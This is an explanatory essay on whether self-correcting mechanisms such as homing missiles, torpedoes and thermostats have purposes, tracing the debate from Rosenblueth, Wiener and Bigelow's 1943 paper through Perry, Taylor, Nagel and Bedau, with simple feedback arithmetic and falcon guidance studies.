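# Goal-directedness without mind: do homing missiles and other mechanisms have purposes?

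## What does a homing missile do, and what is in dispute about it?

A homing missile steers itself towards a target using signals it picks up from that target, such as heat, light or radio waves. A homing torpedo does the same under water with sound. After launch, neither needs an operator. If the target turns, the device turns too, and if a gust or a current pushes it off course, it corrects its course. People tend to describe this in the words they use for hunting animals, saying that the missile "chases" an aircraft, "loses" it and "finds" it again. Since the 1940s, philosophers have argued whether such descriptions are literally true of the missile.

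In *The property of goal-directedness*, the philosopher Tugby (2024) observes that a heat-seeking missile that keeps pursuing its target and gets past obstacles behaves rather like a falcon hunting its prey. He asks what such different things could have in common that would make it appropriate to speak of both as having goals.

That question belongs to teleology (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal), the explanation of things by the ends they serve or tend towards. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728, and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals) much later applied it to the kind of mechanism that steers missiles. Teleological explanations are forward-looking. Tugby's examples in *Teleology* include a knife that is sharp because its function is to cut and bees that huddle to keep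 warm. Similarly, one can say that a missile turned left in order to hit an aircraft. One can also say that it turned left because heat reached its sensor from the left and a circuit moved the fins. Both explanations sound true, and it is not obvious whether the one about hitting the aircraft adds anything about the missile itself.

### One turn of the loop

A homing missile's sensor, called the seeker, registers the direction from which the signal arrives, which is the target's bearing. The control system compares this bearing with the missile's heading, the direction in which it is travelling. The difference between the two is called the error. If the target lies 40 degrees to the left of the heading, the control system moves the fins, which turns the missile left. The target now lies at a smaller angle to the heading, so the fins move less after the next reading. The cycle repeats until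 the missile hits something or runs out of fuel.

Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. It is feedback because the result of each turn becomes part of the next reading, and negative because the correction reduces the error. Biologists draw the same diagram for birds. In *Physics-based simulations of aerial attacks by peregrine falcons*, vision supplies a slightly inaccurate angle to the prey, a guidance rule converts the change in that angle into a command to turn, and the wings and body carry out the turn. The bird's movement alters the geometry between hunter and prey, and vision measures the angle again. Most of this loop is generic, but the flapping flight is specific to the bird.

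Plenty of controlled behaviour has no such loop. MIT's *Introduction to Feedback System Design* (2016) contrasts standing on one foot, where you shift your weight whenever you begin to tip, with kicking a ball at a goal, where you cannot correct the ball in flight. The course notes also describe a robot that must drive from eleven metres away and stop exactly one metre from a wall. In one version, a timer switches the motor off after the time it normally takes to drive ten metres. In the other, a lamp hangs on the wall, and the motor stops when the robot's light sensor reads the value engineers measured one metre away.

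If both robots start from twenty-one metres instead, the timer robot needs a new setting. Doubling the old one will be slightly off, since the time for starting and slowing down does not double. The light-sensing robot needs no change. With larger wheels, the timer robot may run into the wall, while the other still stops where it should. A brighter lamp on the wall does not affect the timer robot, but it makes the light-sensing robot reach its critical reading too early and stop too far away. Feedback lets the light-sensing robot stop in the right place despite changes to its starting point or wheels, but makes it depend on its signal. The same trade-off applies to a homing missile, which is why decoys work on it.

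### A machine that steers towards a light

The arithmetic of feedback is short, and it shows how much can go right or wrong with a single number. Picture a small cart rolling across a dark floor towards a distant lamp. (Such machines are real. In 1912 two American experts in radio control, John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, designed an "electric dog" that followed a light.) Call the angle between the cart's heading and the bearing of the lamp *e*, for error. At each step the steering turns the cart towards the lamp through a fixed fraction *k* of the error. The cart turns through *ke*, so the error that remains is

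*e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*.

After *n* steps, the error is (1 − *k*)ⁿ times the initial error. This assumes the lamp is far enough away that its bearing barely changes as the cart rolls forward. In the table, each cart starts 40 degrees off, and a minus sign means the cart has swung past the lamp and points to the other side of it.

| Fraction *k* | Error in degrees after each correction | Result |
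|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | The cart turns smoothly onto the lamp |
| 1.8 | −32, 25.6, −20.5, 16.4 | It swings from side to side, less each time |
| 2.2 | −48, 57.6, −69.1, 82.9 | It swings wider each time and misses |

With *k* at 2.2, the fifth correction leaves the cart more than 99 degrees off, so it rolls away from the lamp. MIT derives the same equation for a crane that positions itself along a track, with *k* replaced by the strength of the correction multiplied by the length of a time step. The error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Below 1 it shrinks without swinging, and at exactly 1 a single correction removes it. All three carts have the same parts in the same arrangement, and every correction they make is a turn towards the lamp. Anyone who calls the cart that reaches the lamp goal-directed therefore has to decide whether the cart that never reaches it is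 goal-directed too.

The equation also shows how the cart responds to interference. If a kick leaves the cart pointing 30 degrees off and *k* = 0.5, the next two corrections reduce the error to 15 degrees and then 7.5. If the floor tilts so that the cart keeps drifting 5 degrees off at every step, the error settles where the correction equals the drift, at *ke* = 5, which is 10 degrees when *k* = 0.5. That error lasts as long as the floor tilts, just as MIT's crane never quite reaches its mark in a steady wind. The cart also settles 10 degrees behind the lamp if someone carries the lamp sideways so that its bearing shifts by 5 degrees at every step.

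Real bodies also have inertia, so they keep turning after the command to turn has stopped. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Proportional and derivative control* analyzes a motor with considerable inertia and finds that it takes about thirty time steps to settle when corrections are proportional to the error alone. In a harder case, which the chapter likens to steering a car, such corrections fail at any strength. If the correction also depends on how fast the error is changing, the harder case settles in about seven steps. The cart is therefore a fair illustration of the principle, but not a practical design for a missile.

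### Chasing a target and heading it off

The cart points at where its target is now, so it ends up chasing a moving target from behind. A pursuer can do better by heading for where the target will be, as many hunting animals do.

*Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* (Brighton and Taylor, 2019) describes the two corresponding rules. A tail-chaser, like the cart, turns in proportion to the angle between its heading and the line to its target. Peregrine falcons in level flight instead turn in proportion to how fast the line to the target swings, a rule engineers also use in homing missiles. If that line swings by 2 degrees in a second and the bird turns by 2 degrees in the same second, the angle between the bird's heading and the line doesn't change. If the bird turns by more than the line does, it begins to aim ahead of its prey. With a strong enough response,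 the line almost stops swinging, and when the prey stays in one compass direction while the distance shrinks, the two paths will cross.

The rule uses only how fast the direction to the falcon's prey is changing at present. The flight looks like foresight because the falcon heads towards empty air that its prey will enter a moment later. An onlooker may describe the flight in terms of that meeting point, but nothing in the rule corresponds to it.

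Harris' hawks hunt differently from peregrines. Brighton and Taylor filmed five of them in fifty flights after a food lure that zigzagged around a course of pulleys. A mixture of the peregrines' rule and the tail-chasing rule fitted these flights best, predicting the hawks' paths to within a median of 0.34 metres with one setting for all fifty. Each rule alone did somewhat worse even with a fresh setting for every flight (0.46 metres for the tail-chasing rule and 0.51 for the peregrines'), although the margins of error overlap. The mixture produces a tail-chase, which takes energy but is hard for prey to escape by swerving suddenly. In *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* (2021), Brighton, Chapman and colleagues studied captive-bred gyrfalcons on their first flights after an airborne target. The peregrines' rule reproduced 18 of 20 flights, with a weaker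 response than in experienced peregrines, and the tail-chasing rule reproduced 14. Since the birds had had almost no practice, the rule is probably inborn.

One equation describes the flight paths of both the falcon and the missile. This supports the claim that they behave alike, but it leaves open whether the same kind of process happens inside them, because different inner workings can produce the same path. Brighton and Taylor themselves point out that more than one rule would yield the pursuit they filmed. Whether behaving alike is enough for having a goal is a philosophical question, and the answer depends largely on what one takes a goal or purpose to be.

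### What "purpose" can mean

Someone who asks whether a missile has a purpose may have any of four things in mind.

A missile's plainest purpose is the one its makers built it for. People make missiles to destroy targets, just as they make chairs to sit on. Philosophers call a purpose extrinsic if a thing has it only because someone made it or uses it for something. An intrinsic purpose would belong to the thing itself, whatever anyone else wanted from it. Aristotle thought that an acorn has one, which is to become an oak. Nobody doubts that missiles have an extrinsic purpose. The dispute is over whether they also have an intrinsic one, and over what having one would take.

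"Purpose" can also mean an end that a thing's behaviour tends towards. The biologist Daniel McShea, whose account appears on Duke University's *Teleology* page, names the two usual marks of such behaviour. Persistence is the ability to recover from errors, as a torpedo does when it returns to its course after a current has deflected it. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from many starting points. Neither definition includes a designer. Tugby describes theories on which goal-directedness is a "here-and-now" property, fixed by how a system works at present. On these theories, a missile assembled by accident would be just as goal-directed as one from a factory. The end that a machine's behaviour tends towards can also differ from the one its designer intended, as when a weapon turns out to be organised so that it kills innocent people. Tugby takes this example from Arturo Rosenblueth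 and Norbert Wiener, two of the founders of the cybernetic approach.

An old worry about ends of this sort is that they would have to act backwards in time, so that a future collision would steer a missile still in the air. McShea and Tugby both reject this idea. McShea points out that a ship's sound spreads through the water all around it, so the torpedo is within reach of its influence wherever it strays. The torpedo is steered by something that covers a large area and is already present. Tugby adds that an end need never come about, since a knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything. Similarly, a missile that misses was still heading for a target, but the collision can't have caused its flight because it never happened.

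A more demanding sense requires that the thing represent its end, so that some state inside it stands for the end and thereby guides its behaviour. This brings in intentionality, the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) derive the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, but the property covers much more than intending to do something. A belief can be about icebergs, and a film can be about Paris. A thought can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when a person wants a two-ton diamond, whereas a lamp has to be shining before it can turn the cart. It can be disputed whether the cart's sensor reading stands for the lamp or is merely an effect of it. A missile that carries a stored map of its route is a stronger candidate for representation. Even so, many philosophers hold that an encyclopedia is about things only because people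 with minds wrote it and read it, and that the states of a machine are about things only in this borrowed way, called derived intentionality. John Searle drew the best-known distinctions on this point.

Finally, a person can have a purpose consciously. McShea imagines driving to the post office to post a letter. He stops to pick up the newspaper, takes a phone call and detours around a closed road, but still gets there. His behaviour is persistent like a torpedo's, but he also knows where he is going and wants to get there, which few people would claim of a torpedo. McShea doubts that the gap is as wide as it looks. He suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that human wanting has the same kind of causal structure as other goal-directedness. Tugby is more guarded about the word "purpose". As he reads them, scientists who explain things by their functions are not implying that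 every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

### The answers, and the cases that test them

The main positions disagree about which of these senses a missile satisfies and which of them matter. The boldest holds that the missile really has a goal, because having a goal is just being organised to reach some outcome flexibly and with self-correction. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow opened the modern debate in 1943 with an account of purpose along these lines. A second position is that only the people who build and fire the missile have the goal. A third treats talk of the missile's goal as a manner of speaking, a convenient short way to say what the missile will do next. A fourth holds that having a goal is a matter of degree, so that a missile has more of it than a thermostat and less than a cat.

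Some of these positions are compatible. The theories that Tugby describes count the missile's goal as real, but they also hold that goal-directed mechanisms differ from others only in complexity and adaptability, which allows for degrees of goal-directedness. No one in the dispute denies that the missile has a feedback loop, and an engineer who knew every detail of its fins and seeker could still hold any of these positions.

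Philosophers therefore test their accounts on other things, some simpler than a missile and some much more complex. An ordinary mechanical clock has a purpose in the sense that its makers built it to tell the time, but its behaviour shows no sign of one. It has no way to compare its hands with the time of day, so if it runs slow it stays slow. A marble in a bowl behaves more as if it had a goal, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if you push it away. But it has no sensor, and it does this without anyone having wanted it there. Hardly anybody thinks the marble has a goal, which is a difficulty for any account that considers only where things end up.

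The thermostat is similar to the missile. Like the cart, it is a feedback device. It compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap, although somebody else chose the setting and the thermostat doesn't move. Tugby counts it, with some caution, among goal-directed systems, along with his house plants and his readers. A bacterium finds its way to food and keeps moving towards it. Nobody built it to do that, and it needs the food to survive, whereas a thermostat doesn't need warmth. Yet few people would say a bacterium thinks. It would therefore have no goals if goals required a maker, and probably none if they required a mind.

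In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches and waits in front of a mousehole. No mouse comes out, perhaps because there is none. Most people would still say the cat is after a mouse, but a missile that steers only by the signal from its target has nothing to steer by when there is no target.

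## Does steering by feedback amount to having a purpose?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) opened the modern debate by arguing that a cat chasing a mouse and a torpedo steering towards a ship both behave purposefully. They held that purpose shows in what a thing does, so an observer can find it without looking inside, and they did not suppose that torpedoes think. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, estimates that no other modern work on teleology has been cited more than their paper.

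The idea came out of war work. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, meant to calculate from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project was not a success. But it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Rosenblueth came to the subject from medicine. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces his interest in self-regulation to his years at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady.

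### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and his co-authors studied a thing by its inputs and outputs. An output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes it. They left its material and structure to a different kind of study, which they called functional. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. Since that covers falling stones as well as hunting cats, they narrowed it by a series of divisions. Each row of the table divides only the behaviour that got a "yes" in the row above.

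| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a torpedo under power | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a person lifting a glass | Purposeless, or random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct it along the way? | Feedback: a target-seeking torpedo | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
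| Does it head for where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a running mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

The argument depends mostly on the word "purposeful". "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo's goal is then contact with a ship. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they thought voluntary action shows that purposes are real. When you decide to drink from a glass, you choose the end and the movements follow, without your commanding each muscle to contract by a certain amount. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain gets the movements without the choice, which they thought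 was why such experiments had explained so little about voluntary action.

This defence is hard to reconcile with the method. You know what you were trying to do when you reached for the glass without consulting a record of your inputs and outputs. Nobody can know a torpedo's purpose in that way. So the authors begin with a purpose that a person knows from within, then apply the word to anything that behaves similarly. That step may be legitimate, but the example of the glass of water doesn't justify it.

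"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behavior from the outside, which leaves open how the behavior is produced. It ranks predictions by order. A cat makes a first-order prediction, of the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order one, because the stone has a path too, and archery takes a higher order still. The paper suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the orders they can manage. But the peregrine's steering rule contains no future position, and an observer who records only inputs and outputs would still class the falcon as predictive. By the paper's method that classification is correct, since "predictive" describes the kind of path the bird flies. "Purposeful" also describes behavior, so applying it to a torpedo tells us little about what goes on inside.

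### Why the torpedo passes and the clock fails

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view, common at the time, that all machines are purposeful. Their first counterexample was the roulette wheel, which people design to favour no outcome. A clock's designer has a purpose in mind, but the clock's hands do not move toward any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and used the engineers' term servomechanism for machines of this kind.

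This choice of examples contains a good argument. People build clocks, guns and torpedoes alike for a purpose, so the torpedo must differ from the others in how it works rather than in being made for a purpose. However, "intrinsic" here means only that goal-seeking belongs to the machine's performance, which is less than it meant for Aristotle. The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that carrying out a purpose takes more than serving one.

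Purposeful behaviour is called "teleological" when signals from the goal correct it along the way. This definition made teleology respectable, because a teleological system can be fully deterministic and nothing in the future has to act on the present.

The paper is inconsistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because a thing can't reach a goal unless signals from the goal direct it at some time. But it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for any signal from the snake's eyes to reach its muscles in time to alter it. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses: the signal from the goal needed to start purposeful behaviour, and the signals needed throughout teleological behaviour.

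If purpose requires a signal from the goal, the snake in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" still qualifies, because it saw the frog before it struck. The paper's other example is a machine set to hit a shining object although it can't detect light. This machine never receives a signal from the object, so someone else has to see the object and take aim. A gun pointed at a lamp is such a machine, and the paper had already refused to count the gun as purposeful. If the aimed machine does have a purpose, that purpose seems to come from whoever aimed it. It would have been better to drop the example and make a signal from the goal a condition of purpose.

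### The patient with the glass of water

Wiener and Bigelow had noticed a characteristic fault in feedback machines, which sometimes swing wider with each correction, like the cart that missed its lamp. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had the same effect on people. Rosenblueth answered at once that physicians knew of one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

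The 1943 paper describes such a patient. He shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but if someone asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. The authors found the likeness to a badly damped machine so vivid that they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

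This made the comparison useful, because it gave physiologists something to test. It also lends some support to the idea that an arm and a servomechanism share a type of control. But the patient is harder to use as evidence about purpose. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" explains his growing swings by saying that poorly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies. It also defines "teleological" as "controlled by negative feedback". By that definition, the patient's movement stops being teleological when the swings begin to grow, even though he is still trying to drink. His movement could still be purposeful in the paper's wider sense, but then something other than successful feedback makes it so. That is easy to identify in the patient, who agreed to lift the glass and can tell us that he still means to. Anyone watching the machine has only its swings, its wiring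 and the word of its designers to go on.

None of this undermines their more modest claim, that one scheme for classifying behaviour fits both machines and organisms. They acknowledged that the two are very different inside. For example, a television receiver works like a retina with a single cone that scans the scene very fast, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side. They wrote that whether scientists should always study machines and organisms by the same methods depends on whether one group has a characteristic that the other entirely lacks, and that no such difference had appeared so far. That is a weak reason for treating "purpose" as the same thing in both, because if wanting something is more than a pattern of inputs and outputs, they would not have found the difference by a method that ignores what happens inside.

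### A thermostat in 1917

Philosophers had compared purpose with self-correcting mechanisms well before the war. As Nahas recounts, Edwin Holt imagined in 1915 a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other. With this reflex alone the creature can only turn in a circle, but adding a second, arranged the other way round, makes it swim towards the light. Holt compared the single reflex to a rocket that flies wherever it happens to point, and thought that only the two reflexes combined amount to behaviour towards something.

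His Harvard colleague Ralph Barton Perry took up thermostats and steam-engine governors two years later, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. Wiener knew both men from his student days, although Nahas finds only circumstantial evidence that they influenced the 1943 paper. Perry first distinguished these devices from things that merely return to their earlier state. A candle flame bent by a gust regains its shape only because the gust has stopped and the old causes continue as before. The flame does nothing to counter the gust, whereas a thermostat counters the cold. Perry added that human design is not essential to how the device works, and that a thermostat might equally have arisen in nature.

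So far this is the 1943 view in all but name. Perry then asked whether such a device acts for the sake of its result, and answered that it does not. Suppose an open window would cool a room by 3 degrees and the furnace warms it by 3. Environment and response add up to a constant, in this case no change, and Perry wrote the general rule as

E + R = C.

You can work out what the furnace will do from the constant and the draught. It runs because of the cold. For it to run because of the result, the result would have to be the independent variable, so that the furnace ran when running would restore the temperature and stayed off when it would not.

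If an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake, the room gets colder and the thermostat keeps the unit running. This shows that the thermostat never switched anything on because of the effect that would have. An animal that learns can drop an action that fails and try another, and Perry preferred to reserve the language of purpose for behaviour that can be modified in this way. He granted that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's setting "good" and the open window "bad", but he thought the words were more useful elsewhere.

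Like the thermostat, a homing torpedo fails Perry's test. If its rudder were connected the wrong way round, it would steer away from ships for as long as its motor ran. Its corrections depend on the ship's bearing, not on whether they bring the torpedo closer. This seriously limits the comparison with the cat, which can change its approach after a failed hunt, and nothing in the 1943 paper removes that limit. The torpedo's failure doesn't settle whether a purpose requires the ability to learn. A newly hatched animal that moves towards food by a fixed reflex would also fail the test.

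### Taylor's stopped clock

Richard Taylor (1950) examined the 1943 definitions in detail in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The definitions also left "correlation" unexplained. As far as he could tell, it meant only that two things stand in some mutual relation, which is very little to require of a goal.

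Nahas reports two cases that Taylor used to show how little the definition requires. In the first, a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. It has reached a final condition that has a definite correlation in time with an event, the start of the new year. In the second, a weight is added to a roulette wheel so that it tends to stop at the same place. Under the definition, both would become intrinsically purposeful, although the paper that proposed it gives a clock and a roulette wheel as examples of things that are not.

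The broken clock is the more damaging of the two counterexamples, because a breakdown is about as far from reaching a goal as a machine can get. The paper Taylor criticizes did contain the means to exclude it, which was to require that signals from the goal guide the machine. The new year had no effect on the clock, which would have stopped when it did even if the year had begun an hour later. A torpedo's course, by contrast, changes when the ship's course changes, so the torpedo would still count as purposeful. Taylor's case therefore succeeds against the definition of "purposeful" as the paper worded it, but not against the narrower idea that purpose is control by feedback.

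Taylor also argued that one can't single out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This objection is harder to answer by appealing to feedback. Suppose a torpedo reaches a ship, explodes, damages the hull and ends up in pieces on the seabed. An observer who calls the hit its goal, and the pieces on the seabed a mere consequence, probably does so because he knows what navies want from torpedoes. If Taylor is right, the observer hasn't found the purpose in the torpedo's behaviour.

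### The car and the compass

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (October 1950). They complained that Taylor had never explained what he took purpose to be. They also restated their main requirement, that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" (quoted in Nahas) and not from the structure of the thing that acts.

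Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls drove it. It makes hardly any difference to predicting where the car will go next. If the man dodges left, the car turns left in either case. An onlooker who can't see into the car could find out what it is following by watching which movements on the road it responds to, without knowing what anybody wants. The example meets Taylor's objection to the extent that it shows how feedback gives an observer a way to identify the target.

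Observing a car's path doesn't reveal its whole goal. A car that follows a man may be doing so to run him over or to return his wallet, and its path can be the same in both cases until it brakes or fails to brake. Rosenblueth and Wiener settled the matter in advance by telling the reader that the car has the clear purpose of running him down. It is also unclear whose purpose this is. When a person drives, the purpose is the driver's, and nobody thinks the car wants to hit anyone. By hypothesis, the car behaves identically whether a person or a mechanism steers it, so its behaviour alone can't settle whether the purpose belongs to the car. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that they are studying the car together with whatever steers it. But then the comparison depends on whether the mechanism is enough like a driver, which was the original question.

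They responded to the charge that their 1943 scheme counted too many things as purposeful by widening it. The scheme had confined purpose to active objects, but, as Nahas notes, they revised it to include purposeful behaviour in passive ones, such as a compass needle and the weighted roulette that Taylor had raised as an objection. The revision is understandable, because a needle pushed away from north swings back, and over the last quarter-turn the pull on it weakens as it gets closer, much as a steering correction shrinks with the error. Someone who looks only at movements may find it hard to tell a compass from a motor-driven pointer with a magnetic sensor.

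The original scheme had a sound reason for not counting the compass as purposeful, and Perry had seen how important that reason was. A torpedo or an organism has a store of energy that an outside event releases, so a faint sound can set off a large response, whereas the earth's magnetic field moves the compass needle directly. An observer can check this from outside by comparing the energy that goes in with the energy that comes out, so even someone who refused to look at inner structure could draw the distinction. Without it, there is as much reason to call the marble in the bowl purposeful as the compass. The two men avoided inconsistency by accepting the compass, but this strengthened Taylor's case, because he had been asking whether their notion of purpose marked off anything worth the name.

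### Belief, desire and a collapsing chair

Taylor's rejoinder appeared in the same issue. He conceded that they were right to reproach him for offering no account of his own, but not that the omission weakened his criticisms. He was surely correct, since one can show that a definition admits a broken clock without having a better definition. He also cited Stevenson Smith, who had described many self-regulating things as early as 1914 and called what they do auto-adjustment, without feeling any need to speak of purpose.

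Taylor then supplied the missing account, which he traced to Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He held that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will bring it about. This resolves the cases that had caused trouble. The broken clock and the compass have no purposes because they desire nothing. The patient with the trembling hand has a purpose even while the water spills, because he wants a drink and believes that lifting the glass will get him one. The account also explains why, as Taylor observed, people don't usually need to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes.

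This last point counts against the demand that purpose be recognizable from the act, at least if the demand is meant as a definition of purpose. It counts less against the demand as a working rule for scientists, who have to judge the purposes of other people and animals from what they do. Rosenblueth and Wiener could not consistently dismiss the point, because their original paper had based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action.

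Taylor's account partly assumes that machines have no purposes. The patient's case gives us good reason to accept that a suitable desire and belief are enough for a purpose, but not that they are always necessary, and only this stronger claim excludes the torpedo. For someone who thinks that a self-correcting machine has a purpose without having a mind, Taylor's definition just restates the disagreement. Rosenblueth and Wiener are open to the same complaint, since they assumed that purpose can't include anything that behaviour doesn't reveal.

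Taylor also used his terms so broadly that the exclusion is harder to maintain. Because people often act without consciously thinking about what they believe, he allowed for tacit beliefs, and he gave "desire" an equally wide meaning. If a chair collapses under a man, he wrote, we may say that the man believed it would hold him, even though he had not given the chair a thought. But the obvious reason to credit the man with that belief is that he sat down. A torpedo also turns towards the sound of a ship without thinking, and a defender of Rosenblueth and Wiener can ask why it doesn't tacitly believe that the ship is in that direction. Taylor could reply that the man can be surprised when the chair gives way, and that his belief fits with countless others he has about chairs and floors. That would be a reasonable distinction, but it depends on what else the man can do, and a more versatile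 machine might be able to do some of it too.

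## Can behaviour alone show that a system has a goal?

Taylor's broken clock reached a final state once, by accident. One way to exclude it is to say that a thing has a goal only if it keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances change. A torpedo that hits a ship would also have hit it if the ship had turned, or if a current had pushed the torpedo aside. Three writers built definitions on this idea: Gerd Sommerhoff in *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961). They wanted to define goals without using words such as "aim" or "intention". If they succeeded, a sentence about a missile's goal would be shorthand for a pattern of causes and effects that anybody could check by experiment.

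### Many routes to one outcome

Braithwaite began with the circumstances in which a system acts, which he called field conditions. For a torpedo these include the ship's course and the currents. Together with the torpedo's own state at launch, they determine a chain of events, which may or may not end in a hit. Call the outcome Γ. Braithwaite's "variancy" is the set of field conditions that lead to it:

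V = {*f* : the chain of events under conditions *f* ends in Γ}.

Behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if V has more than one member. As Tugby remarks, this is quite a weak requirement. The missile meets it because it can hit an aircraft that flies straight on and also one that turns left. The thermostat meets it because it brings the room to 20 degrees on both mild and cold nights. But the marble in the bowl meets it too, since it comes to rest at the bottom whichever side you push it up.

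Sommerhoff's "directive correlation" requires a system's responses to match its circumstances. A response R and a circumstance E are directively correlated with respect to a later outcome G if both depend on some earlier condition and, as that condition varies over a range, R and E vary together so that each resulting pair brings about G, while mismatched pairs would not.

For a missile, the earlier condition can be the direction an aircraft begins to turn. If the aircraft begins to turn left, it will soon be further left, and the missile, which registers the same movement, steers left and meets it. The same holds for a right turn, but the missile would miss if it steered left when the aircraft went right. A thermostat also fits the definition, because cold weather increases both the heat the room loses and the heat the furnace supplies. A push on the marble determines both how far it moves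 from the bottom and how hard gravity pulls it back. These also match, but for the marble a mismatch is physically impossible. Nagel used this difference to exclude the marble, in a condition that Tugby traces back to Sommerhoff.

### Parts that compensate

Nagel described a system S by the states of its parts, with a further variable for changes in its surroundings. Suppose S is in a condition G. Nagel called a change in one part a "primary variation" if it would take S out of G when the other parts stayed the same. S is directively organised with respect to G if, when a primary variation within a certain range occurs, the parts change so that S returns to G or moves back towards it. The definition does not specify the mechanism that compensates for the variation.

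In Tugby's summary of the definitions, plasticity covers reaching an outcome by different causal paths as well as from different starting positions. Persistence requires the system to compensate for disturbances within a certain range so that it stays on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate, so a current that only speeds a torpedo up on its way to the ship does not test persistence.

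For a missile, let G be a course that ends at the aircraft. A gust changes the missile's heading, and it would miss if its fins stayed where they were, but they move and soon bring it back to G. For a thermostat, G is a room at 20 degrees, the disturbance is an open window and the compensating part is the furnace. The marble is again a problem, since it returns after any push too weak to send it over the rim. A pendulum set swinging by a gust also comes back to rest at its lowest point. Nagel knew of such cases and did not want to count them as goal-directed.

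He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. A marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *r* undergoes a restoring force of about

F = −(*mg*/*r*)*x*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Once *x* has a value, the laws of motion leave only one possible value for F. By contrast, a missile can be 10 degrees off course with its fins in any position at all, as it might be if a wire had broken. Similarly, a room can be cold while the furnace is off. So the missile and the thermostat satisfy the condition and the marble does not.

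### Which variables have to be independent?

Nagel's condition excludes the marble only if one knows which variables the condition applies to. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries five readings and finds counterexamples to each. His standard case of a genuine goal, which Nagel also used, is the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and both change their rates when the animal drinks or sweats.

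| What the condition requires | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length independently of gravity |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| At least two independent restoring forces that work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
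| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuine cases fail, because a system that works properly balances the two |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because it no longer rolls back if someone shatters the bowl |

The requirement of two restoring forces also excludes a thermostat that has only a furnace, although Bedau doesn't mention this. The last reading comes from Nagel's own later defence of his view. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The balance between them therefore depends on how the machine is put together, and not on the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the shape of the bowl also depends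 on how things are put together.

That answer works against Nagel's wording, but the two cases still differ. You can disconnect a governor intact while the engine keeps running, whereas the bowl has no separate part that registers where the marble is and acts on that. Requiring such a part amounts to requiring a feedback mechanism, which Tugby regards as a natural companion to Nagel's condition. This requirement excludes the marble and Bedau's pendulums, but the missile, the thermostat and the kidneys still count as goal-directed.

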